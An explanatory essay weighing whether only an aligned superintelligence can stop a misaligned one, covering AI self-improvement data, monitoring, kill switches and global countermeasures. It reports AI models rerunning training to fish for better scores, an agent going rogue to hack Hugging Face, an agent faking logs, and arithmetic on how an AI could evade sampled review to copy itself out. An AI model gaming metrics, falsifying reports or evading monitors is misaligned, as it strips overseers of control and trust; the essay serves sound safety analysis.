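# Whether only an aligned AI of comparable power can stop a misaligned superintelligence

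## The claim and the ideas it rests on

The claim is that if a superintelligent AI with bad goals ever exists, only an AI of comparable power on humanity's side can stop it. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing harm, have defended versions of this claim for almost two decades, and it shapes what some of them want companies and governments to do now. In this debate, a superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans and human organizations at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and research. An AI is aligned if it reliably tries to do what its legitimate overseers intend, and misaligned if it pursues goals that conflict with their intentions.

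Written out as an argument, the claim has four steps:

1. A misaligned superintelligence may come to exist.
2. Defenses run by people cannot match its speed or its planning.
3. Only comparable intelligence can match them.
4. So safety needs either an equally capable aligned AI or an act that stops such systems from arising.

The argument depends most on premise 3, which does not follow from premise 2. Even if people by themselves are too slow, people with AI tools much weaker than the superintelligence might still stop it. So might something that takes no great intelligence, such as cutting the power to the buildings where it runs. Showing that people are too slow does not rule out these cases, so the claim that only an AI of comparable power can stop it needs a further argument.

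The phrase "defenses run by people" in Premise 2 is also ambiguous. It could mean people working unaided, or people in charge of whatever machines they have. The second reading would include an aligned AI under human oversight, which is what the argument recommends, so the argument would undermine itself. The phrase therefore has to mean defenses that can act only after a person has noticed the danger, understood it and approved a response.

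The claim has stronger and weaker versions. The strongest is that nothing else can work, which one realistic case of something else working would refute. A more cautious version is that nothing else is reliable. On this view, people might catch a rogue AI (a misaligned AI already acting outside anyone's control) through luck or its own blunders, but nobody should rely on that to protect civilization. Lucky cases don't refute this version. It gives a reason to want a defending AI (an aligned AI whose job is to prevent, detect, contain or remove a rogue one), but it doesn't imply that every other precaution is futile. One can also relax the word "comparable" and hold that a somewhat weaker aligned AI is enough if it has, say, more hardware or an earlier start.

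Premise 4 covers two different tasks: stopping a superintelligence that already exists and preventing anyone from building one. Prevention deals with companies, chip factories and governments, none of them superintelligent. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discusses one preventive scheme in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The scheme came from his counterpart at OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki. Each laboratory would adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw language model compresses text, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Kaplan sees drawbacks in using loss this way but shares the aim. He writes that, given how uncertain alignment is, laboratories must avoid self-improvement without human oversight. Such a scheme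 may fail for many reasons, but the lack of a friendly superintelligence to enforce it is not obviously one of them. Premise 3 therefore matters much less for prevention than for stopping a superintelligence that already exists.

Prevention still matters, because defeating one dangerous system does not stop people from building others. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a lay introduction from 2016, describes a scenario in which researchers seal a superintelligence in a cave with no internet connection. Even if the seal holds, other teams could build more. Some researchers therefore look for a pivotal act, one large action by a single actor that takes the world off the path to an AI catastrophe.

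### The main terms

A system that could do better research than an entire drug company and also outmaneuver the company's lawyers and competitors might qualify as a superintelligence. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it outperforms people only at chess.

Alignment concerns what an AI tries to do, not how competent it is. If a hospital asks an AI to shorten its waiting list, an aligned system looks for ways to treat patients sooner, though it may fail. A misaligned one might remove names from the list, and might hide this if it expected someone to object.

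Self-improvement means AI doing the research that makes the next AI more capable. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) calls the full form recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. AI can already do a small part of this. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 reached about 3 times the original speed. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

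Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The *Superintelligence FAQ* illustrates this with an invented scale on which a rat scores 10, an average human 100 and Einstein 200. If machines start at rat level in 2020 and gain two points a year, they match the average human around 2070 and Einstein around 2120, which leaves fifty years to test them and build institutions. But evolution took far longer to get from rats to chimpanzees than from chimpanzees to people, so perhaps the average human belongs at 98 on a scale where Einstein scores 100. At two points a year, machines would then go from average human to Einstein in one year. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from below human ability to far above it in days or weeks.

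Self-improvement could make a takeoff that fast. The FAQ describes an AI that makes a breakthrough in AI research about every nine days, with each breakthrough speeding up the next. Suppose each wait is a tenth shorter than the one before. The waits are 9 days, 8.1, 7.29 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 9 / (1 − 0.9), or 90 days. Within three months the AI has reached whatever physical limits exist. But this result depends on the assumption that each wait is a tenth shorter. If each breakthrough also takes 12 percent more work than the last, each wait is 0.9 × 1.12 = 1.008 times the previous one, so the waits slowly lengthen and there is no explosion. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Ho and Whitfill, of the research group Epoch AI, argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve it.

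A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overpower everyone else. The United States probably lacked one from 1945 to 1949, even though it had the only nuclear weapons, because it had few bombs and no easy way to subdue a continent. A state that could disable every rival's weapons and communications in an afternoon would have one.

### Where the idea comes from

Much of the argument already appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, argued that a safety plan has to survive the fastest plausible takeoff, without committing himself to a fast one. The chapter contains both halves of premise 4. It asks readers to suppose that the first AI to pass some threshold of self-improvement could wipe out humanity if it were hostile. A friendly AI that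 passed the same threshold first might then prevent a hostile one from coming into being or from doing harm.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard vocabulary in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, from which the FAQ loosely adapts its explanations. Bostrom asked whether the first project to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and he tied the answer to takeoff speed. If the leading project is a few months ahead and the takeoff lasts a few days, no rival will be close to catching up when it happens. People are most clearly too slow to respond in a fast takeoff, but there would also be no comparable AI to defend them unless the aligned system got there first. Some people see this as a reason to race to the frontier. A slower takeoff leaves room for several systems of similar strength, but it also gives people more time, which weakens premise 2.

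### How much AI research AI already does

Premise 1 is that a superintelligence may arise and that it may be misaligned. How soon one might arise depends a good deal on how much of AI research AI systems can do, and several groups tried to find this out in 2026.

In September Anthropic published its own estimate of AI involvement in its research and development, along with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which explains what the company measures and why. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude analyzed how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader then rated each kind from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). The scale comes from Epoch AI, whose staff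 had used it to rate more than sixty kinds of task in AI research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at least a collaboration between Claude and people, and none of it was fully autonomous.

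Claude both did the work and graded it in this exercise, so generous grading would inflate the 26 percent figure. Generous grading is less likely to explain the rise, since a steady bias would raise the figures for both months similarly. The share of tasks also doesn't measure the share of progress, because the tasks that remain with people may matter most. Anthropic itself wrote in June that Claude still fell well short of people at choosing what to work on.

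Epoch AI tested that gap directly in October. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that AI agents had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours on AI chips, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and at equal training time the figure fell to 15 percent. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training, and they still did not fully match its method. So carrying out a known idea was a bottleneck,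 as well as coming up with one.

The same test bears on the other half of premise 1. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look good, and their transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion. The behavior is far from a superintelligence plotting against its makers, but it looks much like striking names off the waiting list, because it improves the measured result without achieving the goal.

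Results look better for AI when people define the problem and the scoring. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. However, the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws on two case studies and warns against reading too much into such successes, because the usual benchmarks cover narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify.

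AI can greatly speed up research without being able to do all of it. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees, and published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively credits AI with some 80 percent of the current speedup. The pace estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks and dropping to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. According to a summary by the website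 Globaia, the speedup comes mainly from AI helping researchers; AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions, entirely on its own, to the most important parts of model training.

Doubling the overall pace takes more than doubling the researchers' speed, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. AI capability grows through more training compute and better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, progress in methods has to triple for the total to double. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3. Better methods in turn require both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labor,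 so labor has to become 4 to 9 times as productive. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her guess to about 10. Anthropic staff informally report about 12. The answer is sensitive to the assumed square root. If labor counted for two thirds and experiments for one third, tripling progress in methods would take a factor of about 5 instead of 9.

Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports Benjamin Todd's projection, based on Anthropic's automation figures, that AI research will plausibly be near full automation by the end of 2027. Both projections extrapolate far from a short run of data. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's June essay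 lists several possible ones, including shortages of chips and electricity and the possibility that good research judgment does not come from scaling, though Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

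## Why human institutions may be too slow and too easily out-planned

Premise 2, that defenses run by people cannot match a misaligned superintelligence, contains a claim about speed and a claim about planning. The speed claim is that the AI would finish acting before anyone had approved a response. The planning claim is that people would lose even with time to think, because the AI would find moves they had not prepared for. Evidence for one claim gives little support to the other, since strong defenses built in advance can protect people who respond slowly, and responding quickly does not keep people from being outplanned.

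### Speed

In past emergencies, officials took between an hour and more than a week to approve a response after the first sign of danger. On September 11, 2001, a manager at the US aviation regulator ordered every civilian aircraft over the country to land about an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center. In October 1962, President Kennedy's crisis committee first met about two days after a spy flight photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and Kennedy announced a naval blockade six days later. In March 2019, the same regulator took three days to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its second fatal crash. Software repairs are often slower. In 2019, the US cybersecurity agency gave federal offices 15 days to fix critical flaws in systems connected to the internet, and its order did not bind private companies.

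An AI agent works in a loop. At each step, it reads the result of its last action, chooses another and carries it out. Step times vary widely, but if we assume an average of ten seconds, one agent could take 129,600 steps within the 15-day deadline for fixing a single flaw. A thousand copies working in parallel could take about 130 million.

| Human decision | Time | Steps by one agent at 10 seconds each |
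|---|---|---|
| Ordering all aircraft to land, 2001 | about 1 hour | 360 |
| From spy flight to first crisis meeting, 1962 | about 2 days | 17,280 |
| Grounding the 737 MAX, 2019 | 3 days | 25,920 |
| Federal deadline for a critical patch, 2019 | 15 days | 129,600 |

Counting steps overstates an AI's advantage, because a thousand copies can work through more chains of dependent steps at once but cannot finish a long chain a thousand times sooner. Completed work is a better measure. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, mentions an AI project that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language into another in under two weeks, which would have met the patching deadline. The report's threshold for superintelligence is a system that would reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten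 years to work on one problem, and would do the work perhaps ten times faster. In 15 days, such a system would do about five months of an entire research field's work.

Speed can also defeat a good system of checks. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith works through this in *Option control*, an essay from a series that he has since largely replaced. Suppose an AI needs 1,000 forbidden actions to copy itself out of a company's computers, and reviewers check one action in a thousand at random. The chance that they check at least one of these is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. But at ten seconds per action, the AI finishes in under three hours, so reviewers who read their sample the next morning would learn of the escape too late to prevent it. If the AI needs only five actions, the chance that nobody checks any of them is 0.999^5, or 99.5 percent.

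AI systems could act too fast for human institutions even without a hostile plan. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers a scenario in which groups of AI systems automatically compete for resources and drain an energy supply or a financial market before people can intervene.

The main reply is that thinking faster does not speed up the parts of a plan that happen outside a computer. Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments on living organisms, economies and societies run in real time unless someone can simulate them precisely enough. Building things also takes time, energy and materials. A plan might need 1,000 steps of thought at ten seconds each, or 2.8 hours, and then a machine part that takes three days to arrive, for a total of about 75 hours. Making the AI think ten times faster would cut the total to a little over 72 hours, or by about 3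 percent. A rogue AI that needed new factories, or a new pathogen tested in a laboratory, would face many such waits, some lasting months.

Delays in manufacturing and shipping help the defenders only if they know that something is wrong. An AI could also use that time for work that needs no deliveries, such as stealing money, copying itself to new machines or reading officials' email. So people are too slow for a contest inside computer networks, but they may be quick enough for one that has to pass through factories and ports, if they recognize it in time. Whether they do depends on how well the AI plans to hide what it is doing.

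### Planning

People can know that they will lose to a stronger player without knowing how. In chess, if an opponent's rating is D points higher than yours, the standard formula gives your expected score per game as 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Your expected score is about 0.09 with a gap of 400 points and about 0.01 with a gap of 800. You can calculate this from the ratings alone, without predicting any moves. If you could predict every move your opponent would make, you could play those moves yourself, and you would no longer be the weaker player. Yudkowsky has long applied the same reasoning to superintelligence. On this view, a general's failure to imagine how an AI would beat an army is very weak evidence about what the AI could do.

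Preparing for known attacks may not be enough. If 100 routes lead into a power grid's control system, and its engineers know of 95 and close them all, an attacker who picks a route at random gets in 5 percent of the time, but one who can search all the routes gets in every time. Closing more routes hardly helps against the second attacker unless it leaves none that the attacker can find, and the engineers cannot close routes they do not know about.

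Carlsmith regards this as probably the hardest part of keeping a superintelligence from taking over. Some of its plans might be ones no person would have thought of, and others might be impossible for people to detect until too late. Even the plans people could have thought of may be too numerous to prepare for. He is therefore quite pessimistic about people with only fairly weak AI trying to block every route open to a full superintelligence. But he calls the thesis that only a superintelligent agent can stop another one "worryingly plausible" rather than fully obvious.

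The chess argument leaves out two things. A rating summarizes games already played, and superintelligence and humanity have no such record. A rating also assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. In an online comment replying to pessimism about safeguards, Aharon Azulay says he could beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, if it started without its queen. Safeguards might serve as humanity's extra pieces. Humanity would also start with an advantage much larger than a queen, because it owns the chips, the power stations and the armies.

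Azulay calls the analogy imperfect, and it probably overstates how much protection a handicap provides. Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent were as good as itself, so it sets few of the traps that a person would fall into. A program built to exploit human mistakes would do better from the same position. The rules of chess also forbid taking back a lost queen, whereas a rogue AI might steal computing power or pay people to act for it. The analogy does show that a large enough advantage in other resources can offset superior skill. But we can't infer how large a disadvantage a superintelligence could overcome from the claim that it would out-plan everyone.

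### How much intelligence is worth

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that intelligence decides contests as often as the argument for existential risk from AI assumes. In her view, people are powerful largely because they share discoveries and accumulate them over generations. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. By this reasoning, an AI somewhat smarter than any person would earn a somewhat larger share of what society already makes, rather than invent a whole new technology of its own. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even though the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann joined it.

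This argument works best against AI that is only slightly above human level, which is the kind Grace set out to discuss. A superintelligence, by definition, outperforms whole organizations like the Manhattan Project, not just individuals like von Neumann. Grace also expects AI systems to be better than people at coordinating and at using recorded knowledge, and she accepts that AI systems with the combined ability of a million modern civilizations could probably take over. Her argument still shows that a takeover might require a great deal of thinking, and a rogue AI would need hardware to do that thinking.

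Definitions are a weaker answer to Grace's argument that the fair comparison is between advanced AI and people who have the best tools of the day. An AI artist would have been much faster than a human illustrator of 2015 but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use an image generator. Genewein and colleagues deal with this difficulty by giving the experts in their comparison only the technology of 2010. A system could easily outperform those experts and still have a much smaller lead over an intelligence agency equipped with AI only slightly weaker than that system. But Grace thinks AI agents would keep substantial advantages over people with tools in rapid interactions and fast-changing strategic situations, and a fight over a computer network is both.

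She also offers organizations as a counterexample. Large corporations do things far beyond any individual's ability and pursue goals that differ from the public's, yet people mostly keep them in check. But corporations consist of people, who may refuse an order, leak a document or quit, and who work at the same pace as regulators. A company made up of AI copies might have none of these limits.

Grace also argues that money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty can matter as much as intelligence. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and elephants do not rule gnats despite being smarter. The usual answer is that human minds are too alike for such comparisons to show much. Grace replies that the gap between the best and worst human chess players is about 2,000 rating points, which is large compared with the gap between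 random and amateur play. But chess is an awkward example for her, because the better player almost always wins with a gap that size. The income figures are weaker evidence about a struggle with an opponent that ignores the law, because they come from people who mostly cooperate, under laws that protect less clever people from cleverer ones.

Finally, she asks how much better than humans an AI could be at some tasks. No player can win at tic-tac-toe more often than a careful human, and forks may already be 95 percent as good as they can get. She grants that competitive tasks are different, because a player only needs to be better than the opponent and more skill always helps. Breaking into computers and deceiving investigators are competitive tasks, so her objection is weakest for the tasks on which the planning claim most depends.

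### Limits on any intelligence

Other replies to the planning claim concern limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) criticizes the tacit assumption that self-improvement would stop only at perfect reasoning. Self-improvement might level off much earlier, at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks, or the energy available from a single star. Those limits may still be far above human ability.

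Prediction also has limits. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, which can grow until it affects the motion of visible objects. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the reliable data needed to predict social life accurately often do not exist, and that more computing power cannot supply them. These limits make a long, secret plan less reliable. If a plan has 20 steps that each work 95 percent of the time, and any single failure ruins it, it succeeds only 36 percent of the time. A good planner would revise the plan along the way, but revisions can attract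 attention.

Some problems are also hard to compute. If a widely believed conjecture is true, no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. But *10 quick takes about AGI* objects that this limit applies only to methods that must handle every case, and one particular case may have a regularity that makes it easy. In 2006 mathematicians found the shortest possible route through 85,900 points, far too many to try every order. An attacker also has to solve only the case at hand. Not all the supposed limits are secure, either. Genewein and colleagues list among recent AI results candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard some of these problems are.

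RAND, an American research organization, has tried to turn such limits into defenses. Edward Geist and Alvin Moon's working paper *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025) looked for fundamental limits that would constrain any AI. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, summarizes their 2025 RAND report, which builds on this work and proposes selected limits from computation, information theory and the handling of physical objects as building blocks for security. As Gruetzemacher explains the idea, people do not have to outsmart a superintelligence if they can make it face constraints it cannot get around.

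In their example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. The defenders add protections as AIvan is assumed to be more capable, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics. They take the keys offline, shield the equipment against radio signals, switch to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad. The pad is a list of random digits as long as the message, which Alice adds to the message digit by digit, dropping any carries. If AIvan intercepts a 7, the original digit could be anything from 0 to 9, because each possible digit has exactly one pad digit that would turn it into a 7, and all pad digits are equally likely. AIvan therefore can't work out the message from the intercepted text, however intelligent it is.

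The one-time pad's guarantee of secrecy holds only if the pad is random, secret and never reused. In the 1940s the Soviet Union reused some of its pads. Subtracting one coded message from another that used the same pad cancels the pad and leaves the difference between the two original messages, and American codebreakers eventually read parts of many of them. They could do this without finding any flaw in the mathematics, because one of its assumptions no longer held. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) predicts that a very intelligent AI would get around such limits by finding unexpected ways to make their assumptions false.

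Vermeer and Heitzenrater admit that the security protocols also assume the people who hold the keys won't be manipulated. They say an attacker can use people to get around the protocols, so closing the technical routes pushes it toward persuasion and deception. They regard this as progress, because persuasion may fail and may expose the attacker, and they suggest requiring several people to approve a sensitive action. Suppose five people must agree and AIvan has a 50 percent chance of persuading each. If the chances are independent, it persuades all five about 3 percent of the time. If all five would either accept or reject the same forged order from their superior, the chance stays near 50 percent.

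If 50 sites are guarded this way and their outcomes are independent, AIvan has about an 80 percent chance of getting into at least one. But if it approaches all 250 people, about 125 will refuse, and any of them might report it. The defense therefore depends less on everyone refusing than on someone reporting the approach and someone else acting on the report quickly. Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesize that such safeguards are feasible. The safeguards are meant to make attacks harder and give people time to respond, not to guarantee perfect containment.

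These limits rule out an all-powerful AI, but an AI would not need to be all-powerful to take over. Genewein and colleagues caution that the known limits rarely settle whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular feat. They therefore probably don't settle whether it could overpower human institutions.

Premise 2's claim about speed is better supported than its claim about planning. The speed claim rests on times that anyone can look up, and even Grace's exception for fast-moving situations supports it, although the claim applies mainly to events inside computers. It gives much weaker support to premise 3, that only a comparable intelligence can stop a misaligned superintelligence, because a fast defense need not be an intelligent one. The planning claim would support premise 3 far more strongly, because finding the moves that people miss may well take a mind as good as the attacker's.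 But it extends a lesson from games with long records to a contest that has none, and it leaves open how large a handicap a superintelligence could overcome.

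## What people could do against a rogue AI without an equal AI

A rogue AI needs chips, electricity and usually a network, and people own nearly all of these. If premise 3 is true, people could not take them away from a misaligned superintelligence without help from a comparable AI. How plausible that is depends heavily on how far the AI has spread by the time anyone acts.

### While the AI is still in one place

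A developer that notices the problem early can stop running the model. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its agents had gone rogue during a security test and triggered a hack of Hugging Face, an AI startup. OpenAI has since changed its emergency rules so that a monitoring AI will read what agents write as they reason and alert staff to anything dangerous, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Staff must then pause the agents unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

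A quick pause only helps if someone notices the problem. Anthropic tested its own monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed the same 20 attacks every time and caught only 8 in all ten runs. People designed the attacks for the test, so the figures don't show how often monitoring would miss a real one, but a superintelligence would presumably hide its attacks better than the test's designers did.

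If the developer can't or won't act, officials might cut the power. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that US officials could not do this both quickly and lawfully today. They place cutting the power last among six steps, after monitoring, revoking the AI's credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the building and forcing network companies to disconnect it. Cutting grid power may not stop the AI, because backup power kept data centers running in two recent cases. Officials would also have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so many more sites could host a rogue AI than could have produced it.

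Colgan and colleagues' main example is an agent that a mid-sized firm has adapted for commercial hacking work and runs in rented data center space. The original developer has no control over this version. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, and it sends the firm false logs so that nothing looks wrong. They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI like this one, on hardware that people can identify. The power cut works only if the AI needs longer to set itself up elsewhere than people need to detect it and issue an order. If detection takes two days and the order takes three, an AI that can move in four days escapes.

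The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would settle some of the legal questions. It would let homeland security officials order a company to shut down a model that had taken a risky action its developer did not intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*). Developers of the most powerful systems would also have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or stop them (Lieu, 2026, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*). Congressman Ted Lieu was still seeking the bill's passage in late November (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*). These powers would do little about copies that an AI has already placed on machines its developer does not control.

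### Once it has spread around the world

In his RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asks what the United States could do alone, at short notice and with global effect, against an AI that is spreading worldwide and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. These conditions exclude cutting power to particular data centers and trying to deter the AI or persuade it to stop. Vermeer also sets aside missile strikes on power stations or computing sites because they would be hard to carry out globally. The three remaining options are nuclear explosions high above the ground, a shutdown of the internet, and AI tools built to fight the rogue AI.

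The explosions would damage electronics. Each one produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden voltages in wires. At the usual estimate of peak strength, 50,000 volts per meter, an antenna one centimeter long picks up 500 volts, which could destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, which would leave 50 volts. Large data centers may well have such good shielding, even though nobody built them to withstand a nuclear pulse.

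The pulse also weakens with distance. One explosion could affect more than a million square kilometers, but only about 100,000 square kilometers would get more than 75 percent of peak strength. Vermeer estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometers, would take about 150. They could not all happen at once, because the upper atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover after each one.

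The plan makes sense only if four assumptions hold. The pulse has to disable the machines, which nobody can check without setting one off. The United States has to have enough suitable warheads and missiles. Other nuclear powers have to refrain from retaliating against what would look exactly like a first strike. And the pulse has to harm the AI more than it harms people. That last assumption may well be false because the pulse threatens exposed power lines more than shielded servers. An AI with protected robots and backups might recover while hospitals and waterworks had no electricity. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold for a global attack.

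Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but it is harder than it sounds, because the internet has no central switch. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- Backbone companies could withdraw their routes. Networks constantly tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest carriers withdrew these announcements at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But many of those carriers are outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the change.
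- Officials could take over the root name servers, which sit at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. There are 13 of them, run by 12 organizations. Nine of the organizations have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Because other machines store copies of the records, most lookups would fail only after about a day.
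- Crews could disconnect the physical links. There are more than 1,500 internet exchange points, where networks join, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private cables would still carry some of it.

Attacking the name servers may barely affect the AI, even though they look like the easiest target because there are few of them. People need names because they can't remember long numbers, but a program can store the numbers and use them directly. If carriers withdrew their routes, the AI might also find new ones through networks it controls. Meanwhile, people would lose much of their banking, traffic control and emergency communication.

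Even a complete shutdown of the internet would only contain the AI. It would stop the AI from reaching new machines and keep its copies from coordinating, but copies already on servers would remain and could keep running wherever they had power. If people reconnected the network before removing these copies, the AI could start spreading again, so they would have to remove it from every machine it had reached and organize that work without the internet.

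### Sending AI after it

To remove a rogue AI, Vermeer turns to other AI, specifically narrow tools with little or no autonomy. One kind, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto the machines the rogue AI uses and use up their computing power on pointless calculations. It would need to break into systems and keep changing itself to survive there. Ideally it would have an off switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

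The other kind is a hunter/killer AI, which would track the rogue AI from machine to machine and delete it. It would have to break into systems, beat an opponent that adapts, and stay under human control or be reliably aligned. Vermeer suspects that making the hunter strong enough may be incompatible with keeping it under control. If it must wait for permission before each move, it may lose to a rogue AI that can act freely, but if it has the same freedom, it could become a second rogue AI. A separate AI could supervise the hunter, but its restrictions might also slow the hunter too much.

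The hunter would have one clear advantage in its access to computing power. Governments could give it whole data centers, while a rogue AI would probably have to steal its computing power one poorly guarded machine at a time. If safety checks halved the work the hunter got from each chip, but it had ten times as many chips as the rogue AI, it would still do five times as much work. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions, provided that capability depends on computing power. More chips would let the hunter search more machines at once, but they might not let it recognize a trick it was not clever enough to understand.

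Premise 3 depends heavily on which of these matters more. If extra hardware is enough, a less capable AI could stop the rogue one; otherwise, the hunter has to be the equal aligned AI that the premise calls for. Vermeer considers AI tools the most promising of the three options, but highly speculative. He concludes more broadly that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has already spread, so people should plan together beforehand and, above all, prevent the situation.

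That conclusion gives premise 3 only limited support. Vermeer looked for measures that one country could take suddenly and alone, which ruled out much of what people might do with preparation and allies. He also suggests combining measures, such as deploying AI tools first, shutting down the internet to limit further spread, and keeping nuclear explosions as a last resort. He accepts that even the combination might fail.

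### Deciding to act

Someone also has to order all these measures, and RAND has tested how officials might do this. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. The 50 participants played the National Security Council committee that would advise the president. They included 7 current or former senior US officials and 10 current or former government staff, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

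The opening round began after a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were reported worldwide, and nobody knew who was responsible. The organizers asked the players whom they suspected, how the United States should respond and how it could prevent another attack. In the next round, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through systems around the world and were taking over factories. Nobody knew the agents' goals.

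The players got stuck on who was behind the attack because the right response depended on the culprit. If China had done it, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to head off a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks, and they could hardly do both. Some steps made sense in either case, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised and strengthening the defenses of power and water systems, but they would not have defeated any of the suspects.

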